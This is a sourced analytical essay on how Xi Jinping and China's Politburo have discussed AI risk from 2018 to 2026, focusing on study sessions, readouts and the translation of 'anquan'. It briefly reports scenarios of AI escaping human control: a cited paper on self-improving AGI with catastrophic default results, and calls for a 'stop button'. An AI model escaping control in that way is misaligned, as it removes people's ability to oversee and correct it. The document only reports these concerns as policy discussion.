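# What China's leaders say about the security risks of AI

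## How the Chinese leadership makes its views on AI known

The Chinese Communist Party governs China through a small group of officials who do not debate policy in public. Outsiders learn these officials' views on artificial intelligence mostly from resolutions, summaries of meetings, and speeches that the party edits before publishing. Most of the important texts come from Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary since 2012 and also China's president. He chairs the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior officials, which held its first study session on AI in October 2018 and its second in April 2025.

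Foreign readers disagree about whether these texts show fear of AI systems escaping human control, concern for party rule, or concern about China's dependence on foreign technology. They also disagree about whether the leaders put growth ahead of caution and how early they took the dangers seriously. Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of a few phrases, and Chinese uses one word for both "safety" and "security". To interpret the texts, a reader therefore needs to know who issues them and how officials put them together.

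### Who speaks, and with what authority

The Central Committee, the largest of the party's leading bodies, meets behind closed doors about once a year in a session called a plenum. In October 2026 its members heard Xi report on the Politburo's work and adopted a resolution on party discipline, according to *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. A plenum resolution is the most authoritative text the party issues between its five-yearly congresses, and officials everywhere have to act on it, but the wording can be very general. The plenum of July 2024, for example, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The following spring, an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, could identify few results beyond one new association.

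Between plenums, the Politburo meets roughly once a month to make decisions, and it often holds a study session on the same day. *High Politics in China* (2026), a review of the 2025 meetings by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, includes a typical case. On 29 September 2025, the Politburo heard a report on reactions to the draft of the next five-year plan and decided to send a revised draft to the Central Committee, then held a separate study session on religion. On 25 April 2025, a few weeks after new American tariffs, the Politburo discussed the economy at its meeting and AI at its study session. A report that it "decided" something about AI that day would confuse the study session with the meeting. The Center for Strategic Translation notes that the agendas of the Politburo's inner group, the Standing Committee, rarely become public.

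The National Security Commission, a separate party body also under Xi, coordinates policy on threats to the state. It publishes little, but other party bodies take up its themes. According to *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore 2020), Xi set out a "comprehensive national security concept" at the commission's first meeting in April 2014, and the Politburo held a study session on the concept ten days later.

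Plans and regulations from the State Council, the government's cabinet, and the rules that ministries write under them, turn general instructions into tasks for particular agencies. A minister's speech or article has less authority. It is good evidence of what his ministry thinks but does not commit the Politburo. A party study list for October 2023 reflects this ranking. The Beijing Institute of Technology (2023) made Xi's articles, his instructions and the official summaries of Politburo meetings required reading, and an essay by the education minister optional.

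### A study session from start to finish

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, began the collective study sessions in December 2002. At a typical session, an outside expert lectures the Politburo on one subject, and the general secretary then gives a speech. *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (Hart, 2021) counts 151 sessions up to June 2021, about eight a year. The current Politburo, in office since October 2022, held its 27th session on 30 July 2026, according to a list kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

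According to Gore, a Politburo member may propose a topic from the field he oversees, or the party's General Office, a policy commission or a research institution may submit one. Zhengzhou Evening News (2010), drawing on interviews with lecturers, similarly reported that top leaders named some topics themselves, while General Office staff chose the rest from current issues and sent them up for approval. Gore and Hart both believe that Xi has the final say, but they infer this from his position and neither states it as certain.

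The Central Policy Research Office, the party's in-house policy staff, then looks for a lecturer with help from the ministries concerned and, Gore presumes, vets the lecture. Preparation takes months. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations who lectured in 2004, took four months and several mock seminars to prepare a 45-minute talk, and ChinaTalk's contributor mentions as many as three dress rehearsals. Xi has brought in more officials and executives as lecturers than Hu did, and has sometimes held sessions without a lecturer. Given this process, a lecturer's earlier opinions are weak evidence of what the Politburo heard and weaker evidence of what its members concluded, though they do show whom the organisers thought suitable.

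The members usually meet in Huairen Hall, inside the Zhongnanhai leadership compound. The lecture lasts about 80 minutes and often includes policy suggestions, which the party calls "work recommendations". About 30 minutes of questions and discussion follow, and the general secretary closes with about ten minutes of remarks. Gore takes these timings from a Chinese article of 2012, so they are more reliable for Hu's sessions than for Xi's.

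Xinhua then releases an official summary, or readout, which consists mostly of Xi's speech even though the lecture and discussion take up most of the session. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2026) gives the full readout of a January 2026 session in Chinese and English. Two sentences cover the lecture and discussion, and nearly everything else is Xi's speech. Readers learn that the lecturer made recommendations and that the members "engaged in discussion", but not what anyone recommended or asked.

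Sometimes the party later prints the speech itself in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical journal. The delay varies widely. Jeong's *Xi Jinping, Ahead of Lunar New Year, Says "No Achievement Without Ideological Unity"* reports that a speech of 25 October 2022 appeared in January 2023. A November 2015 speech on Marxist economics came out only in August 2020. The *Qiushi* version of the 2015 speech, reprinted in Northwestern Polytechnical University's *西北工业大学党支部学习参考* (2020) for the university's party branches, is in the first person, and Xi begins by explaining why the Politburo was studying the subject. A readout is a third-person summary of what Xi "stressed" and "pointed out". Xi Corpus Atlas, an online collection of his texts, never merges the two kinds, according to its *Methodology*, because the wording of a readout is that of the people who summarised the speech. Printed speeches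 are also limited as evidence, because editors choose which ones appear and most are never published.

A study session adopts no document and has no legal force, but officials treat Xi's speech there as an instruction. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes how leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong provinces called meetings to act on Xi's speech after the AI session of April 2025. Ministries also cite the speeches. Hart gives the example of official blockchain guidelines from 2021, which refer to a speech Xi gave at a 2019 session.

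How much thinking takes place in the sessions is harder to judge. ChinaTalk's contributor holds that they mostly broadcast views the leader has already formed. Gore is harsher, describing them as policy signalling or "political charade". But Zhang Li, an education official who lectured in 2006, remembered a heated discussion and linked it to later subsidies for poor rural pupils. However, his lecture took place under Hu, and he has reason to view it favourably.

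Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) reports that roughly a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions have been on technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023. The Politburo had held 24 sessions by then, so a quarter is about six. The two periods overlap because this Politburo dates from October 2022, so the figures are not a clean comparison between it and its predecessor. They also measure only attention to technology, not how much of each session dealt with its dangers.

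### Safety, security and the party's formulas

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English tends to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies. Chinese officials can use *anquan* without specifying which they mean, so translators into English usually have to choose.

At the study session of 28 February 2025, on public order, Xi called for stronger work on "food and drug safety, and network and AI security", in the Takshashila Institution's translation. The Chinese word is *anquan* in each case, so the last item could also be translated as "AI safety". That would group AI with food and drugs as a product that may hurt the people who use it, and the natural remedy would be testing and inspection. "AI security" groups it with computer networks that somebody may attack or abuse, which sounds like work for the police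 and the internet regulator. Translators have disagreed on another phrase from the same session, with Takshashila writing that Xi called for reforming the "public security governance model" and CSIS using "public safety" instead.

The translated titles of Chinese documents don't reliably show whether they are about safety or security. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) presents a Chinese think tank's "AI Security White Paper", but the passage on "security" soon turns to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, material that English-speaking researchers would class as safety. Conversely, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of a draft national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, whose title includes "Basic Safety Requirements" for generative AI. CSET judges that the standard is mainly about stopping AI systems from producing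 content the party objects to, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) therefore urges caution towards claims that China and the West worry about the same things. It also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who disagrees and argues that the official term has begun to include international concerns, including existential risk.

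*Anquan* can refer to political security, meaning the safety of party rule, which has no real counterpart in English discussions of AI safety. A chatbot that works as its makers intended can threaten political security if it gives users a forbidden account of the party's history. At the February 2025 session, Xi gave political security priority and said it consists of the security of state power, the political system and ideology. He mentioned AI in his next sentence, in the list with food and medicine, so it is unclear from the readout alone which kind of danger he had in mind.

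"Development and security" is the party's standing formula for weighing growth against protection from danger. Xi told officials in February 2025 that both are "hard truths" and that they must plan for the two together. The formula doesn't specify how much weight each should get. It appears almost everywhere, including in the communiqué of the October 2026 plenum on party discipline, as printed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *20-ият ЦК на ККП публикува официалното си комюнике от Петия пленум* (2026). Its use in a speech on AI therefore doesn't show that the speaker is especially worried about AI, though the words around it may be more informative.

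### Comparing one text with the next

Party leaders rely on fixed formulations, called *tifa* (提法). Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, describe them as a code in which leaders announce collective assessments and new policy, and have updated a Cold War method for reading it. In this method, an analyst compares two official texts on the same subject, preferably of the same kind and in Chinese, and notes what the drafters have added, dropped, moved or promoted to the headline. A new phrase in a prominent place may reflect a new assessment. The analyst then checks whether the phrase also appears in texts on unrelated subjects and whether ministries later adopt it.

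The newsletter AI Safety in China compared the readout of the April 2025 AI session with the 2018 readout and the 2024 plenum text, and found the latest wording on risk more specific. Relying on English versions of the readout can be misleading. Xi called AI a possible "international" public good, but Xinhua's English report changed this to "global". ChinaTalk's contributor considers that a mistranslation and thinks the original leaves more room for deals with chosen partners. AI Safety in China's summary also uses "global".

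Several things limit what this method can prove. Because editors prepare the published text, a new phrase may be Xi's own or a drafter's, and an omission may only reflect a lack of space. According to Asia Society's *China 5*, summaries of regular Politburo meetings sometimes refer to sensitive items only as "other matters". Outsiders also can't tell whether the members agreed with Xi, argued with him or stayed silent, because the readout would look much the same in each case.

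When the leaders of several provinces repeat a phrase of Xi's within days, they are publicly declaring their alignment, which Chinese officials call *biaotai* (表态). Their statements are therefore not separate evidence of concern.

There are also few texts. The Xi Corpus Atlas describes an apparent surge in ideological vocabulary early in one term that shrank when every speech was given equal weight, because a few long documents had produced much of it. Even fewer texts deal with AI. Comparing two study sessions held six and a half years apart can show that the wording changed, but not when or why the leaders changed their minds, if they did.

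### What "risk" meant in January 2026

The study session of 30 January 2026 was about "future industries", the young sectors that the leadership hopes will support later growth. Trivium China lists nuclear fusion, quantum computing, biomanufacturing and embodied AI (AI that acts through robots and other machines) among them. The lecturer, Yu Xiaohui, came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Xi spoke of disruptive technologies, of risks, and of balancing development and security, so a keyword search for official warnings about AI might wrongly include the session.

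The word for risk, *fengxian* (风险), occurs twice in the Chinese readout. The first time, Xi says that future industries take a long time to cultivate and carry high *market* risk (市场风险大). This is the risk that an investor loses his stake or a company fails before its product sells. Xi's response is more state support for the technology, through better fiscal and tax policy, finance for technology firms, training and recruitment.

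Short English summaries make Xi's point about risk less clear. Trivium China writes of support for "long-cycle, high-risk technologies", which a hurried reader could take to mean dangerous ones. The Asia Society's summary describes the high market risks as "requiring stronger governance systems". But the readout discusses governance in a separate paragraph, where Xi gives a different reason for it, that the development of these industries touches many areas.

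The second mention of risk is in that later paragraph, where Xi asks officials to balance development and security, find effective ways to regulate and "guard against related risks". The word "risks" here could refer to accidents, misuse, or public money wasted on duplicate projects. The readout does not make clear which, and it does not mention artificial intelligence.

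## What Xi and the Politburo said about AI risk from 2018 to 2024

The Politburo's only study session on AI in these years took place on 31 October 2018. Most of the leaders' other remarks on the dangers of AI are a sentence or a clause in a text on the economy, national security or culture. The main exception is a diplomatic proposal that Xi announced in October 2023. The meaning of these brief remarks depends heavily on the sentences around them.

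### The first study session on AI

Xi had mentioned the subject six weeks before the session, in a letter to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) reports that he wrote that AI raised new issues in "law, security, employment, ethics and governance", and that countries needed to cooperate more closely to deal with them. He did not describe what might go wrong in any of these fields.

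The lecturer on 31 October was Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist who sat on the committee advising the government on its 2017 AI plan. DigiChina translated Xinhua's Chinese readout in full because the official English reports left out much of the detail. Nearly all of the readout is about growth. Xi calls AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning it pulls other industries along. He wants Chinese researchers at the forefront of basic theory, Chinese firms to exploit the country's data and large market, and officials to use AI in schools, hospitals, elder care and city management.

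Xi discusses risk in only two of the text's roughly thirty sentences, both near the end. In the first, he asks for stronger "analysis and prevention of potential risks in the development of AI", and wants officials to protect the people's interests and national security and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). In the second, he asks for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws and ethical principles to keep AI's development healthy.

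Xi doesn't say what the potential risks are. Earlier in the speech he lists "autonomous operation" among AI's new features, but he doesn't describe it as dangerous. Just before the sentence on risk, he asks for deeper use of AI in public security, so he sees AI as a police tool as well as a possible source of harm. He also wants core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", which is a concern about depending on foreigners. Readers may therefore take "controllable" to mean controllable by China.

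Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, reads the phrase roughly this way. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he writes that senior leaders used it for years in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI, rather than the technical safety of the systems. The 2018 readout supports him on national security, which Xi mentions in the same sentence. The readout is less clear on sovereign control, since "controllable" could equally describe a machine that does what its operator wants. Translators have also differed over the first word. DigiChina chose "secure" in 2018, but two contributors from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, preferred "safe" in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session.

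The readout of the session records only that Gao explained the subject and made suggestions. Three years later, in 2021, he co-authored a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human being's. The paper considers a system that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human thinking. Gao and his co-authors argued that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan takes the paper as an early sign that influential Chinese scientists were thinking about such risks, but it doesn't show that Gao raised them in his 2018 lecture. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, he still described AGI as a distant possibility.

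### Three short statements in 2023

Over the next four years, ministries and regulators were more active on AI than the top leadership. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on recommendation algorithms and then on deepfakes. Companies had to evaluate the *anquan* of their algorithms. According to Sheehan, the purpose was to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and of material that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese technology firms hurried to build their own chatbots.

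The Politburo took up AI risk on 28 April 2023, at its regular meeting on the economy. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide translates the readout's one sentence on AI as an instruction to attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence" (通用人工智能), to build an innovation ecosystem, and to attach importance to preventing risk (重视防范风险). He calls this the first Politburo meeting readout to promote general AI. Both the term and its pairing with risk were new at this level.

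The press read the Politburo's statement as a warning. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* says the leaders have "gone public with their concerns" about AGI. The newspaper's translation supports this reading, because it has the Politburo promoting AGI "but at the same time" taking risk prevention into account. The Chinese sentence has no "but". The translator added it, though the Politburo may well have meant a contrast. The original consists of three parallel clauses, and the same verb, 重视 ("attach importance to"), governs both the development of general AI and the prevention of risk.

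The Chinese term for general AI is also less precise than "AGI" suggests. Heide notes that translators render it as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context. The state-run Economic Daily, explaining the Politburo's sentence, defined it as an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. That definition could fit the superhuman machine in Gao's paper or, on an optimistic view, a good chatbot.

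The most concrete evidence of which risks the Politburo meant is what other officials were doing at the time. Earlier that month, the Cyberspace Administration had published draft rules that would require companies to submit generative AI products (systems that produce text or images) for a security assessment before release. According to the South China Morning Post, the rules were meant to keep out content about subverting the regime, violence or pornography. You Chuanman, a scholar of regulation at the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told the newspaper that the issue was essentially the content these systems produce.

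The Beijing city government, however, interpreted the instruction more broadly. In the weeks after the meeting it issued two documents on general AI, which Heide regards as guidelines for carrying out the new policy. Most of their measures are about growth, such as pooling and subsidising computing power and collecting better training data. On risk, the city wanted security assessments for models capable of "social mobilisation", or swaying public opinion on a large scale. It also wanted independent non-profit bodies to develop tests for models, and more research on "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what people actually intend. So at least one group of officials thought the Politburo's clause on risk could cover technical safety as well as censorship, though this doesn't show what the Politburo had discussed.

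A month later, on 30 May 2023, Xi chaired the first meeting of the National Security Commission in its new term. Xinhua's Chinese readout mentions AI in one phrase, 提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平, which the State Council's English version translates as "improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence". This is the second of five listed tasks. The first is maintaining political security, and the others are building a system to monitor and give early warning of national security risks, developing national security law, and educating the public about security.

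The phrase can be translated in more than one way. The Chinese runs the nouns for network, data and AI together without punctuation, so the first two could be separate items or a single one. Heide, apparently translating the same words, has Xi asking for "a raised level of AI safety governance". This version omits network data and changes "security" to "safety", so an English reader would probably think of testing advanced models. A translation that keeps "security" and "network data" sounds much more like work for the internet regulator.

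It was new for the party's top security body to put AI on its own list of tasks. The commission did not describe any danger from AI. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) nonetheless reported that the party "has warned of the risks posed by advances in artificial intelligence". The readout's dramatic language, including a call to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios" and for "dangerous storms", is in an earlier paragraph and is about national security as a whole. The commission also adopted documents on risk monitoring and on security education, but neither of the titles given in the readout mentions AI.

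The order of the list is weak evidence that the commission saw AI mainly as a threat to party rule. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, describes political security as central to Xi's whole idea of national security, so it would probably have headed the list whatever came next. Bloomberg (2023) reported the meeting alongside a new counter-espionage law, a crackdown on consulting firms and restrictions on chips from the American company Micron, so the phrase about network data and AI may reflect fear of foreign spying as much as fear of what chatbots tell Chinese users.

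The Politburo returned to AI on 24 July 2023, at its next quarterly meeting on the economy. It asked officials to "promote the safe development of AI" (促进人工智能安全发展), according to Xinhua's Chinese report. The Politburo dropped the word "general" and the separate clause on preventing risk that it had used at the previous meeting, but it now applied *anquan* ("safe") to development itself. The phrase appears in a paragraph on building a modern industrial system, alongside the digital economy and advanced manufacturing. The risks the Politburo discussed at length that day were those of the property market, local government debt and small banks.

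### The Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October 2023, Xi said China would launch a Global AI Governance Initiative, speaking at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and investment. Government websites published the full text two days later. It makes eleven proposals to other countries, about seven of which deal with harms or safeguards against them. The initiative does not regulate AI inside China, but Xi announced it himself, and it is by far the leadership's longest treatment of AI risk in this period.

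The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers in its opening paragraph to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". The Chinese government opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's politics. It wants joint action against terrorists, extremists and organised criminals who misuse AI, and asks major powers in particular to be "prudent and responsible" with AI in the military field. It also makes proposals on privacy, stolen data and discrimination. Finally, it opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. This is plainly a complaint about the United States, though the text does not name it. By October 2023, Washington had been restricting the sale of advanced chips to China for a year.

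Foreign readers have most noticed a sentence in the fifth proposal, which covers testing AI systems according to their level of risk. It says that organisations developing AI should make the technology more explainable and predictable and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Chinese text, which the Cyberspace Administration published alongside the English, reads 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下. The wording specifies that humans should control AI, which the word "controllable" had left open in 2018. Sheehan traces the idea to a set of ethical norms that an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued in September 2021. By 2023 it also had the general secretary's endorsement.

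Sheehan points out that human control is also a central concern of researchers who worry about extreme risks from AI. The sentence is compatible with that worry, but the initiative does not describe a machine escaping from its operators. It combines human control with AI that people can review, monitor and trace, which one might require of any important software. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also did not treat human control as central to the proposal. Its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists "core components" that include risk-based testing, help for developing countries and opposition to exclusive groups, but not human control.

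Chinese diplomats could be blunter. In July 2023, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The quotations are from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI and wants governments to cooperate to prevent it. An ambassador's speech has much less authority than a text Xi has announced, and the Initiative contains neither phrase. Zhang sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General for circulation to member states, with a covering letter dated 23 October 2023 (Zhang 2023, *Global AI Governance Initiative*).

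Much of the rest of the document repeated earlier language. Its aim of making AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" added "equitable" to the 2018 phrase. It also called for countries to put equal emphasis on development and security, a version of the standing formula adapted for foreign audiences. The official English says AI should develop "on the premise of ensuring social security", which in English means pensions and benefits, but the Chinese term, 社会安全 (*shehui anquan*), means the safety of society.

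A few weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China joined the United States, the European Union and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. A vice-minister of science and technology represented China. Sheehan is cautious about what the signature proves, because the declaration placed no new requirements on those who signed it, and Chinese officials had often said they feared being shut out of international rule-making. The Initiative, too, may express the leaders' worries about AI, but they also had diplomatic reasons to publish it.

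### The Third Plenum

The next important statement came in July 2024, in a long decision on economic and social policy that the Central Committee's Third Plenum addressed to the party's own officials. The party produces such a decision about once every five years. A single clause deals with AI safety. In the official English translation, the party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", in which the party wants regulation of AI safety but doesn't promise that AI will be safe.

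In earlier texts, leaders had asked officials to pay attention to risk, prevent it or improve governance. The plenum issued an authoritative decision telling them to build a regulatory system. It did not specify which agency should run the system or what powers it should have.

The clause gives no examples of unsafe AI, so Sheehan infers its meaning from its position in the decision. It appears in the part on national security, in a subsection on "public security governance" that also covers disaster prevention and relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological risks. He concludes that the party had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He also says "with confidence" that the clause is not about the content generative AI produces, because the decision deals with that briefly in a separate section.

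The separate section is a good argument, and it distinguishes the plenum text from the draft rules of April 2023, which were largely about content. But the clause comes immediately after a call to strengthen the cybersecurity system, which suggests hackers and leaked data more than an epidemic. The commission had also grouped AI with network data the year before. "Public security governance" could cover both kinds of danger, and the drafters may have had no reason to choose between them.

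The party's publications in the following weeks did not settle the question. According to Sheehan, an official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. A later opinion article in the party newspaper People's Daily came closer to discussing those risks. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and into ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. The party's study guide to the decision went further still, but it belongs with the party's other explanatory writing.

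### Generative AI and nuclear weapons

On 28 October 2024, Xi told a Politburo study session on culture that with the emergence of new technologies such as generative AI, officials must coordinate development and security (面对生成式人工智能等新技术的涌现，要统筹好发展和安全). He said nothing about generative AI beyond this standing formula. Of the statements described here, this is the first in which he or the Politburo named generative AI, and it came almost two years after the release of ChatGPT.

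The sentence ends a passage on how technology can help culture. Xi wants to use information technology to improve how people create and produce cultural works, and to turn China's cultural resources into an advantage. He probably meant cultural or ideological security, such as whether machine-made works would carry acceptable values, but he doesn't say so. The party's own editors seem to have treated the remark as one about culture. When Dangjian.cn, a website run under the party's propaganda department, reprinted it in a July 2026 collection of Xi's statements on AI, the editors put it in the section on exchange between civilisations rather than the one on risk awareness.

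In November 2024, at their final meeting before Joe Biden left office, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI paraphrases this as public agreement that AI "should not be given control of nuclear weapons", citing a Politico report rather than either government's record of the meeting. The paraphrase is a little broader than what the two leaders agreed, which would not obviously exclude a computer system that interprets radar signals or recommends a response to a commander, because such a system does not make the decision to launch.

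Xi had already endorsed human control over AI in general, and prudence in its military uses, in the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative. In November 2024, he and President Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political understanding, not a treaty, so neither country was legally required to show the other how it was keeping its word.

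## What Xi and the Politburo have said since 2025

The Politburo returned to AI in April 2025, six and a half years after its first study session on the subject. Since then Xi has also spoken to Chinese scientists and foreign governments about the dangers of AI. The party has published three of his 2026 speeches in full. Xinhua's summaries of them leave out several of his more specific remarks about risk.

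### The study session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo met to study how to strengthen the development and supervision of AI, according to the readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* credits him and his former supervisor with founding China's first research institute for AI in 1986. He also started a national competition for self-driving vehicles. Failures in such vehicles can kill people, but whether Zheng discussed this risk with the Politburo is unknown. Xinhua reports only that he explained the subject and made suggestions, as it did for Gao Wen in 2018.

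Xi's speech takes up six paragraphs of the readout, and risk comes fifth. The first four cover AI's strategic importance and China's remaining weaknesses; basic research, advanced chips and software; the use of AI in industry, with the data and computing power this needs; and government support and training. The sixth covers international cooperation. The headline follows the same priorities. It calls for self-reliance, a focus on applications, and "orderly" development, and only the word "orderly" suggests caution.

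Xi uses "controllable" twice, apparently in two senses. In the paragraph on chips, he wants hardware and software that are "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), meaning foreigners can't cut China off from them. In the paragraph on risk, he wants AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. He has already dealt with foreign dependence by then, so he probably means, at least in part, that people should be able to control what AI does. He may also mean that the authorities should be able to control how people use it.

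Xi opens the paragraph on risk by saying that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks and challenges. He gives no example of an unprecedented risk. In 2018 he had spoken only of "potential risks". In the Chinese text on Dangjian.cn, the opportunities are 前所未有 ("never existed before") and the risks are 前所未遇 ("never encountered before"). The one-character difference is probably meant to avoid repetition.

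He is more definite about what officials should do. He wants them to speed up work on laws and regulations, policies, norms for the use of AI, and ethical guidelines. These differ mainly in how much force they have. A regulator can punish a company that breaks a law. A norm might tell hospitals when a doctor has to check an AI diagnosis. Ethical guidelines usually have little effect unless an agency makes them a condition of funding or approval.

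Xi also called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In May 2023, the National Security Commission had called for monitoring and early warning of national security risks in general, and Xi now applied the idea to AI. The readout doesn't describe these systems, but the wording implies that monitoring comes first, then warning, then response.

Technical monitoring means testing AI systems, or watching them in use, to learn what they can do and how they go wrong. For example, a laboratory might check whether a new model can break into computer networks. Early warning requires officials to decide in advance which test results are alarming and whom the testers must tell. Emergency response begins once harm has started or is close. An agency would need the legal power to make a company withdraw a model or disconnect it from other systems, and enough practice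 to do so quickly. Without monitoring, officials would have little basis for warnings, and warnings are of limited use if no agency has the power to act on them.

The same arrangements could deal with a chatbot that spreads rumours or a model that attacks a power grid, so they don't show which danger Xi had in mind. Geopolitechs infers from the passage that China will probably tighten its regulation of AI in the coming years. That is a reasonable inference from "speed up", but in the readout Xi doesn't set a deadline or assign the work to a particular agency.

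### AI at meetings on other subjects

On 28 November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on governing the online environment. Its official headline calls for lasting mechanisms to keep cyberspace clean and does not mention AI. The headline appears in *2025年12月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2025), a monthly study pack from 前沿交叉科学院党委, a party committee at the Beijing Institute of Technology. The lecturer was Shi Jianzhong of the China University of Political Science and Law.

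In *Xi Jinping*, an article for the advocacy magazine Bitter Winter, Hu (2025) describes the session as a plan to use AI to crush dissent before it surfaces. Hu quotes milder official phrases, in which AI is a "support condition" for governing the internet and should help officials "better understand public opinion". Hu may be right that the party intends to study public opinion in order to stop protests, but "regime survival", the goal that Hu says AI is meant to support, is Hu's phrase and not Xi's.

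Xi also wanted officials to cut off the "interest chains" behind disorder online, meaning the profits that companies and promoters earn from it. Hu reports that Xi asked for stricter guidance of the agencies that manage online influencers. In these passages, Xi treats people and firms that publish unwelcome content as the threat, and AI as one way to deal with them. In 2018, he had also recommended AI for police work.

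The Central Committee's October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for full implementation of AI Plus, the government programme to spread AI through industry, services and administration. They also called for stronger AI governance and listed the same instruments as Xi had in April: laws and regulations, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines. A separate passage on national security listed AI, networks and data among the new fields in which the state should build up its security capabilities.

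In January 2026 ministers and provincial leaders attended a course on the October plenum at the Central Party School. Trivium China reports that, according to a Xinhua disclosure on 24 January, the balance between developing AI and managing its security risks featured prominently in the session of 20 January. The officials at the session run the ministries and provinces that would have to write the rules and operate the monitoring systems Xi had asked for, but the disclosure does not show what they concluded. By May, party committees had Xi's speech to the course as study material. It is listed in the contents of 前沿交叉科学院党委's *2026年5月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2026), a later pack from the same committee in Beijing.

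At the Politburo's study session on future industries on 30 January 2026, Xi asked officials to guard against unspecified "related risks", according to the readout. The full speech, which universities were reprinting by June, gives more detail. In it, Xi (2026) asked officials to prepare for new types of risk such as technology getting out of control (技术失控), ethical failures and the misuse of data. He again called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He therefore had in mind dangers from the technologies themselves as well as the market risks he mentioned elsewhere in the speech. However, he was talking about future industries in general, so the technology that might get out of control need not be AI.

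Xi also told officials to keep learning about science and technology. He repeated his earlier warning that leaders who don't understand technological trends are like blind men feeling an elephant. He wanted regulation to leave new industries room to grow while still managing them well.

Xinhua's editors reduced a list of three dangers in the January speech to the words "related risks", and they may have shortened Xi's April 2025 remarks in the same way. The lack of examples in the April readout is therefore weak evidence that he gave none. Dangjian.cn quoted the April speech in July 2026, but its wording matches the readout and adds no detail.

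The Politburo does not appear to have held another study session devoted to AI between 25 April 2025 and 22 July 2026. The latest study session in Dangjian.cn's collection of Xi's statements on AI, published on 22 July 2026, is the one from April 2025. In April 2026, the newest session in CSIS's *Translation Category*, a list of translated Chinese texts on technology, was the January session on future industries. Neither source is a complete list of sessions, and both predate the Politburo's 27th session, on 30 July 2026.

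### "Double-edged sword": the speech of 8 July 2026

On 8 July 2026 Xi spoke to about 4,300 people in Beijing at a joint meeting of the national science awards, the Chinese academies of sciences and engineering, and the national association for science and technology. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full speech the next day. Xi made six points about science policy for the new five-year plan. The last was about the governance of ethics and *anquan*, after points on the organisation of research, its links with industry, young scientists, spending and the evaluation of researchers.

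Xi opened this final point with AI, saying that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly apparent (日益显现) as they developed and spread faster. He asked officials to follow new technologies closely, clarify ethical standards in fields such as AI and the life sciences, and get better at assessing risks, monitoring them and responding to emergencies. He then asked for stronger protection of key sites and facilities, which seems to mean guarding laboratories and infrastructure more than testing AI systems. Finally, he wanted China to have more say in international rules.

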